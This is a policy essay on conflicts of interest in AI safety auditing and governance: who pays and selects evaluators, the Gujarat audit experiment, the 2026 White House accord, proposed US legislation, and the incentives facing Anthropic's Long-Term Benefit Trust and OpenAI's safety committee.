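A company that pays its evaluator can discourage damaging reports without hinting at a favour. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep that client for ten years. If a damaging report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the evaluator $1 million on average, ignoring interest. This has the same effect as a $1 million side payment for silence, except that it is legal. The threat of leaving is also credible, because changing evaluators costs the company little.

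Rules against fees that depend on results, such as the one in California's SB 813, do not remove this pressure, because they do not cover whether the company hires the evaluator again next year. Brundage and colleagues also point out that AI companies are free to choose whether to give evaluators access to their next models. An evaluator that takes no money from a company may therefore still soften a finding to stay on good terms with it.

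Companies can also shop for a favourable report, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the power-grid fault. A company that hires one gets a clean report 40% of the time. If it can quietly hire three and publish only the best report, its chance of a clean one rises to 78%, or 92% with five. Outsiders would struggle to notice. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies and evaluators negotiate their contracts case by case and keep them confidential, and that the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was.

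Price competition lowers the quality of evaluations when the company needs a report but does not care how good it is. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $400,000, the computing bill for METR's investigation, and a rival offers to rerun the company's own tests for $50,000. If either report satisfies the rule, the company saves $350,000 by choosing the rival. The careful evaluator must then do less work or lose the client.

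The usual defence of having the audited company pay is that both sides care about the evaluator's reputation. A company that wants customers and investors to believe its report has a reason to hire an evaluator known to be strict, and an evaluator with many clients has a reason not to ruin its reputation for one of them. This works only if readers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one before something goes wrong.

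### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had well-known reputations to protect, and their readers were sophisticated. But before the financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the one whose rating it used.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts that banks sell in slices. The agency's surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so the agency evidently had people who could do better. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.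 Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both found what one would expect if agencies were protecting their income.

The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which issuers would pay rating agencies up front. An agency could then earn something even if the issuer preferred a rival's rating, but issuers still chose the agency. A few years earlier, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of requiring companies to change their financial auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform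 in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

### The Gujarat experiment

They had already tested such a reform themselves, with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private firms audited the plants in the study. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

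The system's formal rules were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year and needed a new certificate every two years. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, which would also void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

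Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid gave an average of roughly 24,000 rupees, which was less than the researchers estimated a proper audit would cost at most plants, so auditors must often have skipped some measurements. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry went to court to have the requirement abolished on the ground that the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

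Rotation probably failed because a plant that had to replace its auditor after three years also picked the successor, who needed the plant's goodwill just as much. The threat of decertification probably failed because it had no force unless someone measured the pollution again, and hardly anyone did.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions that had to file this kind of audit. In each region, the researchers randomly chose about half the plants, 233 in total, for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

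- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced. The agency measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
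- From the start of the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants too, to check the auditors' readings. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

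The new system made auditors 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result holds when comparing the same auditor's reports under each. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than only replacing bad auditors with good ones. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias went away when the incentives changed. This is encouraging about cultural capture, since Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

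The plants also responded by cutting pollution. About six months after the last audit, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

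### How far the result carries

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Plants could no longer dismiss an auditor who reported bad news. Backchecks could expose a false reading, and the better fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. The researchers have some non-randomised evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year had a separate effect. A government that adopted only the random assignment, or only the central pool, would be using a design that the experiment did not test.

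*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, recommends that Gujarat adopt random assignment, backchecks and fixed payments. It also describes a second experiment, in which retired officials increased government inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. The regulator then cited more plants for violations. But a preliminary analysis found no statistically significant fall in pollution, so more inspections evidently did not have the same effect as more trustworthy audits.

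Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder in AI than in pollution control. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar number, but two competent teams may explore an AI model in different ways and find different faults. A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty. The planted faults described earlier could help, since the body would know the right answer.

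The number of audits each auditor does also matters. If 20% of audits are backchecked at random, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has an 11% chance that none of them is checked, while an AI evaluator who falsifies two large evaluations has a 64% chance. To reduce that to 11%, the body would have to repeat about two evaluations in three. Gujarat could afford backchecks because each auditor did many similar jobs.

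### Who could pay instead of the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest discussion of payment in the AI literature. Its lead author works at AVERI, an organisation devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them would gain from a larger market for audits. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim. It lists four alternatives to payment by the company, which a government could combine. The strengths and weaknesses below come partly from the paper and partly from the incentives discussed so far.

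| Who pays | Why the evaluator might be more honest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They pay claims if the evaluator misses a fault | Their losses stop at the policy's limit |
| A pool run by the regulator | The company cannot withhold the fee | Officials become the client |
| A levy on the industry | No single company controls the money | An industry body that runs it may prefer lenient evaluators |
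| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They want to know what they are buying | Each would rather let another customer pay |

Brundage and colleagues give particular attention to insurers and regulators. An insurer has a strong interest in measuring risk accurately, but only the part it covers. Suppose a policy pays out up to $1 billion, and a fault has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. Finding the fault saves the insurer $10 million a year on average and society $500 million, so the insurer would refuse to pay for many tests that society should want. The developer also chooses its insurer, so it could look for one that sends friendly evaluators. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in how insurance and AI assessment develop.

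A levy can be small. If five developers each spent $5 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.1% would raise $25 million, more than sixty times METR's $400,000 computing bill. An industry body or an independent entity could collect and distribute the money. The question of who controls such a pool is part of the wider problem of who funds an institution.

Changing who pays the evaluator achieves little if the developer still chooses it. If a levy paid whichever evaluator each developer selected, an evaluator that wanted to be paid again next year would still have to please a developer, and developers could still shop around. The Gujarat reform changed both who paid the evaluator and who chose it.

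Brundage and colleagues recommend none of the four alternatives, explaining that there is little evidence about how well they work and that the best model for leading AI companies remains unclear. They ask for urgent research, and for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the sector grows much further. Their caution is reasonable, since the best experiment available tested four measures together, and on factory pollution rather than AI. But waiting also has a drawback, because once companies have settled into relationships with evaluators they chose themselves, both sides have something to lose from a change.

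### Safeguards that leave the company as the client

Until evaluators are paid differently, Brundage and colleagues propose limiting how much an evaluator depends on any one company. The evaluator's fee should not depend on what it finds, and it should keep auditing separate from consulting and disclose its financial ties in a public register. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor or narrow a test's scope to avoid unfavourable findings. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice they say has improved results in financial auditing.

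Brundage and colleagues would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue comes from a single client. Other professions often question a firm's independence once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI evaluator could hardly stay below that limit. Even if its only clients were six leading developers who all paid the same, each would provide almost 17% of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that evaluators could take on clients outside the small group of leading developers. The second idea seems better, because a higher threshold would not reduce the evaluator's dependence on each client.

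Evaluators have begun to write such rules for themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the forum's first standard, AEF-1, as barring payment that depends on the results and requiring evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a company. The standard also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods, so that they can do more than repeat the company's tests. The forum recommends its standards as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. Common terms help evaluators resist pressure, because a company gains less by threatening to go to a rival that insists on the same conditions, but the standard has no such effect on evaluators that ignore it.

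Auditors in Gujarat already faced severe penalties and limits on their workload, which suggests that written safeguards alone may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after the Enron scandal to decide who may audit American public companies, inspect the auditors' work and impose fines. An AI version could commission the equivalent of backchecks and withdraw accreditation from evaluators that fail them.

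### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess this too, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

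Under the third layer, companies will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). "Partner" is an odd word for a relationship that is supposed to be independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

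Under the accord, the company selects and hires its own auditor, which is the simplest form of auditee-pays. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so companies can hire auditors who have no licence and dismiss them without anyone's permission. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. This gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and some of her proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would favour firms like hers. She does not object to companies choosing and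 paying their auditors, which is also how her own industry usually works.

The board committee could reduce the problem without new legislation. Under the accord, it receives the external auditor's reports. If it also had the sole power to hire and dismiss the auditor, managers whose product the auditor might delay would lose their most direct way to put pressure on the auditor. The committee would still be responsible for the company's interests, so this would help less with faults that mostly hurt outsiders.

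### State laws and bills in Congress

MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of SB 813 and AB 1405, both now law in California, agreed in June to amend the two bills to work together. SB 813 leaves the choice of evaluator and the fee to the company. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies mandatory independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois bill and similar laws in California and New York.

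Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which the nonprofit Fathom wanted states to set up voluntary certification by third-party panels, with some legal immunity for companies that prove they meet the standards. Immunity would persuade more companies to volunteer, but it would also make a certificate more valuable and so give companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient panel.

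The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. It would create two kinds of check, one of which is a yearly outside audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor to check that they follow their own published safety plans. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the results. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence.

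Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the safety plans are good enough and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less opportunity to get a finished report softened. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Compulsory access matters as much as the fee, because the verifier would not have to fear losing access to the next model.

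Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises an earlier draft that gave this job to the director of CAISI. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence for several reasons, including if the verifier lost its independence from the AI industry or if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection. The second reason would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This resembles a vigilant incentive, with the licence in place of the payment. The licence would be almost the only thing a careless verifier could lose, because the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

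Under the bill, the developer hires the verifier. The sections on auditing and verification do not stop the developer from replacing it with another licensed verifier, and they leave conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulations. A verifier would therefore have to satisfy both a client that can leave and an official who can take away its licence. The Secretary of Commerce appoints that official, so the arrangement guards against capture by companies but makes political capture easier. Panels of experts could advise on licences, which may help, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers are independent in practice.

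The table compares these arrangements with the one in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can remove the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Regulator | Regulator |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Nobody | Company |
| California's SB 813 | Company | Company | State, if the evaluator wants approval | Company; the state can withdraw approval |
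| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Company | Company | Nobody | Company |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Company | Company | Commerce Department | Company; the department can revoke the licence |

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. An evaluator with no licence to lose would have less reason to resist a client.

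Anthropic had taken a tougher position on blocking models earlier in the year. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which compares proposals from that period, reports that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter a model's release if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risk. OpenAI's proposal gave the government only an advisory role. Fathom campaigns for independent verifiers, so it has an interest in presenting the idea as widely accepted. If adverse reports have legal force, a lenient report is more valuable to the company, so the government has more need to control who chooses the evaluators.

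### Objections to random assignment

None of the American rules or bills in the table takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. One practical reason to hesitate is that there are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced AI. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Conflicts of interest would disqualify some of these people from some assignments, and a lottery among two or three evaluators may give a company the same one as before.

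Drawing an evaluator at random from a small pool is still better than letting the company choose. Suppose four evaluators are qualified and one is lenient. A company that can choose will pick the lenient one every time, while a random draw selects it a quarter of the time. If the company can reject one evaluator before the draw, for example because of a conflict of interest, the chance rises to a third, and if it can reject two, the chance rises to a half. So companies should have to give reasons for a rejection, and somebody else should decide whether the reasons are good.

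The assignment does not have to be random. The evaluator is free from the company because the company does not choose the evaluator, and an official could match evaluators to models by skill. But a lottery also prevents the official from sending a strict evaluator to a company out of favour with the government and a lenient one to a friend.

Companies also have secrets to protect. An evaluator that tests one developer this year may test its rival next year, and a developer may reasonably prefer an evaluator it already trusts. Frequent draws would expose those secrets to more evaluators. With five evaluators in the pool and a new draw every year, an average of 3.7 would have tested a given company after six years. With three-year assignments, the average would be 1.8. Longer assignments give evaluators more time to grow close to the company, but in Gujarat's scheme the plant could not have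 rewarded that closeness with another contract.

Confidentiality rules can deal with much of the remaining risk of leaks. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require yearly auditors to read sensitive material on the premises and would let them limit the notes auditors take. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team. Developers also face some of this risk with evaluators they choose themselves, so the need for secrecy supports strict handling of information more than it supports letting developers choose.

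A more serious objection is that random assignment could lose specialist knowledge. A pollution reading is much the same job at every plant, but AI evaluators specialize. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive people, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods that examine a model's internal workings. A simple lottery could send biology experts to look for the power-grid fault. Drawing only from evaluators with the right expertise avoids this but may leave only one candidate. Another option is to draw the lead evaluator at random and let it hire specialists. The FRONTIER Act already allows verifiers to subcontract parts of their work while remaining responsible for all of it.

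Experience with a company's systems also helps. Suppose an evaluator that knows the company finds 80% of serious faults, while a newcomer finds 60% and reports them all. The experienced evaluator is the better choice as long as it hides less than a quarter of what it finds. Nobody knows what share AI evaluators hide, if any, and finding out would require repeat tests.

Backchecks would supply that information, and they would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to add once companies have hired their auditors. A company could keep the specialists it knows while the government picked a second team at random to repeat some of their work. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, since it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But the order could leave it to the developer to obtain that assessment, and a second evaluator chosen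 by the developer would be under the same pressure as the first.

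## Members' financial stakes, appointment and removal

An evaluator's finding has little effect until somebody with authority acts on it. In many governance bodies, voting members have that authority, such as those on the board committees planned under the White House accord or the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors. Some members may own shares in the company they oversee, and somebody appointed or elected each of them.

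### How a shareholding changes a vote

Suppose the company with the power-grid fault is worth $100 billion, and a committee must decide whether to delay the release, which would cost the company $300 million. Releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage, $10 billion of which would fall on the company through lawsuits and lost customers. The delay saves society $500 million on average, which is more than it costs. But it saves the company only $100 million on average, so shareholders lose $200 million, or 0.2% of the value of their shares.

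A member who receives a fixed fee of $50,000 a year and owns no shares is paid the same whichever way the committee votes. A member who receives the same fee but owns $5 million of shares loses $10,000 if the committee votes for delay. If news of the delay makes investors suspect worse problems and the share price drops by 5%, that member loses $250,000.

| Member's shares | Loss if the price falls 0.2% | Loss if the price falls 5% |
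|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $200 | $5,000 |
| $5 million | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $100,000 | $2.5 million |

Suppose a member would give up as much as $30,000 to vote the way the committee's purpose requires. If their vote is certain to be decisive, the member switches to supporting release once their holding exceeds $15 million (middle column) or $600,000 (last column). If the vote has a one-in-five chance of being decisive, both thresholds are five times as high. Share options have a stronger effect than shares. An option to buy a $100 share for $90 is worth $10 if used today, and a 5% fall in the share price halves that value.

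Owning shares in the company can give a member a reason to delay a release. If the company would have to bear $40 billion of the damage, the delay would save it $400 million on average, and a purely selfish shareholder would vote to delay. Shares bias the vote towards release when most of the damage falls on outsiders. A member who owns shares in a rival company has a reason to favour delay, because the rival gains from it.

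### Selling, blind trusts, recusal and disclosure

Governance bodies have four common ways of dealing with a member's shares.

| Remedy | What the member does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Sells the shares | Friendships, old loyalties and hopes of later work |
| Blind trust | Gives the shares to a manager who trades without telling the member | The member's knowledge of what went in, until the manager sells it |
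| Recusal | Stays out of decisions about the company | The shares, informal influence over colleagues and an empty seat in the vote |
| Disclosure | Tells colleagues or the public about the shares | Both the shares and the vote |

Divestment is the most thorough option, but it can be expensive. A researcher who paid almost nothing for $5 million of shares could owe more than $1 million in US federal tax on selling them. The US government lets officials who must sell postpone this tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but a private committee cannot offer its members that deferral. Shares in an unlisted company may also be hard to sell. Anthropic's became easier to sell in November 2026, when the company went public at $83 a share, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A listing also spreads a company's shares through pensions and index funds, so a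 ban on every indirect holding would exclude almost everyone with savings.

A blind trust suits a member with many small investments. It does little for a member whose wealth is nearly all in one AI company where they used to work, because they know what the trust holds until the manager sells it. If their employment contract forbids a sale for two years, they will know what the trust holds throughout that time.

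Recusal can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose each of a committee's five members has a 60% chance of favouring a delay, and a delay needs three votes. It passes 68% of the time. If one member steps aside and three votes are still needed, the chance falls to 48%, and if two step aside, it falls to 22%. Under that rule, an absent member has the same effect as a vote for release. If the rule instead requires only a majority of those voting, the three remaining members approve the delay 65% of the time. Replacing absent members with alternates would avoid the problem.

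These remedies are all harder to apply in AI because companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, so the people who best understand the models often have a financial stake in them. There are also so few leading companies that a member who steps aside from decisions about one may miss much of the committee's work. A committee could reserve its votes for people without shares and invite shareholders to give evidence. It would then depend on the shareholders' advice, and knowing about their interests would help only if members could correctly allow for them.

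### Why telling people about a conflict may not help

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people make that allowance. Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins seen briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned about this incentive.

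| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing the conflict made advisers exaggerate by about another $4. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who had not been told, while their advisers earned more. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice, or because they felt free to pursue their own interests once guessers had been warned.

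*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern when people estimated house prices. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people can trust an adviser less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it looks like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

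Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose one tended to avoid it. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced biased advice when the people receiving it could pay to punish the adviser. Estimating the coins in a jar is very different from advising on AI policy, and professionals have reputations that student volunteers lack. But readers of an expert panel's report have a harder task than the people guessing the coins did. If a member with disclosed shares puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, readers can't tell whether an unbiased estimate would be 6% or 20%.

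A governance body should use members' financial disclosures to decide who may vote on a particular company and who should draft the text about it, rather than leave the public to correct for members' bias.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to remove its trustees' financial stake. They own no shares, receive none of the company's profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's 2026 announcement that former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke was joining them. In October 2026, the other trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

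When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said its board had chosen the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, now in consultation with the company. By comparison, Federal Reserve governors serve for up to 14 years, and the president can remove them only for cause. A short term makes a seat less secure. If a trustee earned $100,000 a year and hoped to serve for another five years, an act that made re-election 20 percentage points less likely would cost the trustee $100,000 on average. The trustees vote on re-election, not the company, so the pressure would come mostly from fellow trustees who disliked conflict.

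The stock rule applies to trustees only while they serve. In August 2026, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company, but the move shows that a trustee without shares can still have a career interest in it.

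#### What the trustees can do

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of the seven. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must notify the trustees before certain major actions, and the trustees advise its leaders on decisions about risk.

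In the power-grid case, the trustees would have two weeks to learn of the fault and persuade their four directors to delay the release or, if that failed, to replace enough directors to change the vote. The power to appoint directors is better suited to choosing careful leaders in advance than to stopping a particular release.

An empty seat further weakens the trust's influence over the board. On October 7, 2026, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trust's fourth director had resigned in May, and the trustees had not yet replaced him. Because the chief executive breaks ties, the trust's directors could not outvote the others while the seat was empty.

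Those directors may also have financial interests. Anthropic observed in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders. A rule against trustees owning shares does not by itself prevent the people who vote on releases from owning them.

#### The founders' share

The October filing also created a share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use these votes, they follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

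Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares when Anthropic filed, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so each founder holds about 1.4% of the company. A $300 million delay would cost each founder about $4 million, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost each about $1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce these losses to about $850,000 and $200 million. They could give away 98% of their shares, and with them most of their financial interest, and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

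#### Who can change the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to normally agree on changes to the trust with either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. The trust agreement stayed private for years. As late as October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

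The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the failsafe makes the design workable. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, summarises their paper, which calls trustees and similar overseers "mission guardians". Fried expects the guardians to push the company in a certain direction but back off before investors remove them. He gives the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as an example of a company whose guardians had no such limit. When Unilever bought it in 2000, independent directors kept the power to protect its social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode them by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, and later spun off its ice cream business.

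Fried and Reiter wrote before the October filing, which changed who holds the failsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If so, outside investors alone can no longer restrain the trustees, but executives can if their staff support them. The trustees may need to restrain those same executives. Most employees with shares would also lose money if a release were delayed.

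#### The case for the design and the case against it

Anthropic argues that its trust is needed because of the people who would suffer if something went wrong. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with the company, but the general public has no contract with it. Under ordinary corporate law, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit, but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust is supposed to give most directors a reason to care about the opinion of people who gain nothing from a higher share price.

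Anthropic wants the trustees to focus on extreme events and does not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. They would, for example, ensure that leaders check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that an untested structure needs a way to be corrected. That is reasonable, since a trust that nobody could change might also be captured, leaving the public no way to repair it.

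The critics mainly doubt the trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the company has never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The founders' new share strengthens this objection as long as the founders and employees agree. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after the founders leave, which would weaken the objection.

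Trustees also need a reason to use their power. A trustee on a fixed fee, like the salaried engineer in Tirole's workshop, has no special reason to look hard for trouble. Forcing a delay would bring weeks of conflict with executives and perhaps public criticism, while a trustee who did nothing would suffer only if a disaster followed and people blamed the trust. Trustees may well act out of conscience, and Anthropic chose people with reputations to protect, but the pay rule only removes a reason to favour release and doesn't give them one to oppose it.

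It would help to require the trust to publish a reasoned decision whenever an evaluator reports a serious fault, because a trustee who ignored the report would then have to defend that choice. The trustees would also need staff who could explain the fault to them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its first members included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field. This may be one drawback of choosing people with no stake in an AI company.

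ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is no public record yet of the trustees forcing the company to accept a large loss, so neither side can cite a decision that settles the argument.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI gave its overseers more direct power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The committee could stop the release of the model with the power-grid fault without replacing anybody. But nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board. Committee members may therefore have to veto a plan they helped approve as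 company directors.

OpenAI's earlier board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and, apparently, a motive to use it. According to OpenAI, its independent directors held no equity. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way, Altman returned, and the directors who had been most concerned about safety lost their seats. Gioino quotes Fried's verdict that they "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". The board's legal right to dismiss Altman gave it little control because the staff could make the company worthless by leaving. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat, whatever their charter allows.

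### Donor ties on the UN's scientific panel

A company can gain from the UN's scientific panel on AI only by influencing what the panel's experts write. The General Assembly resolution that set up the panel in 2025 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not bar them from having any. It also limits how many members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

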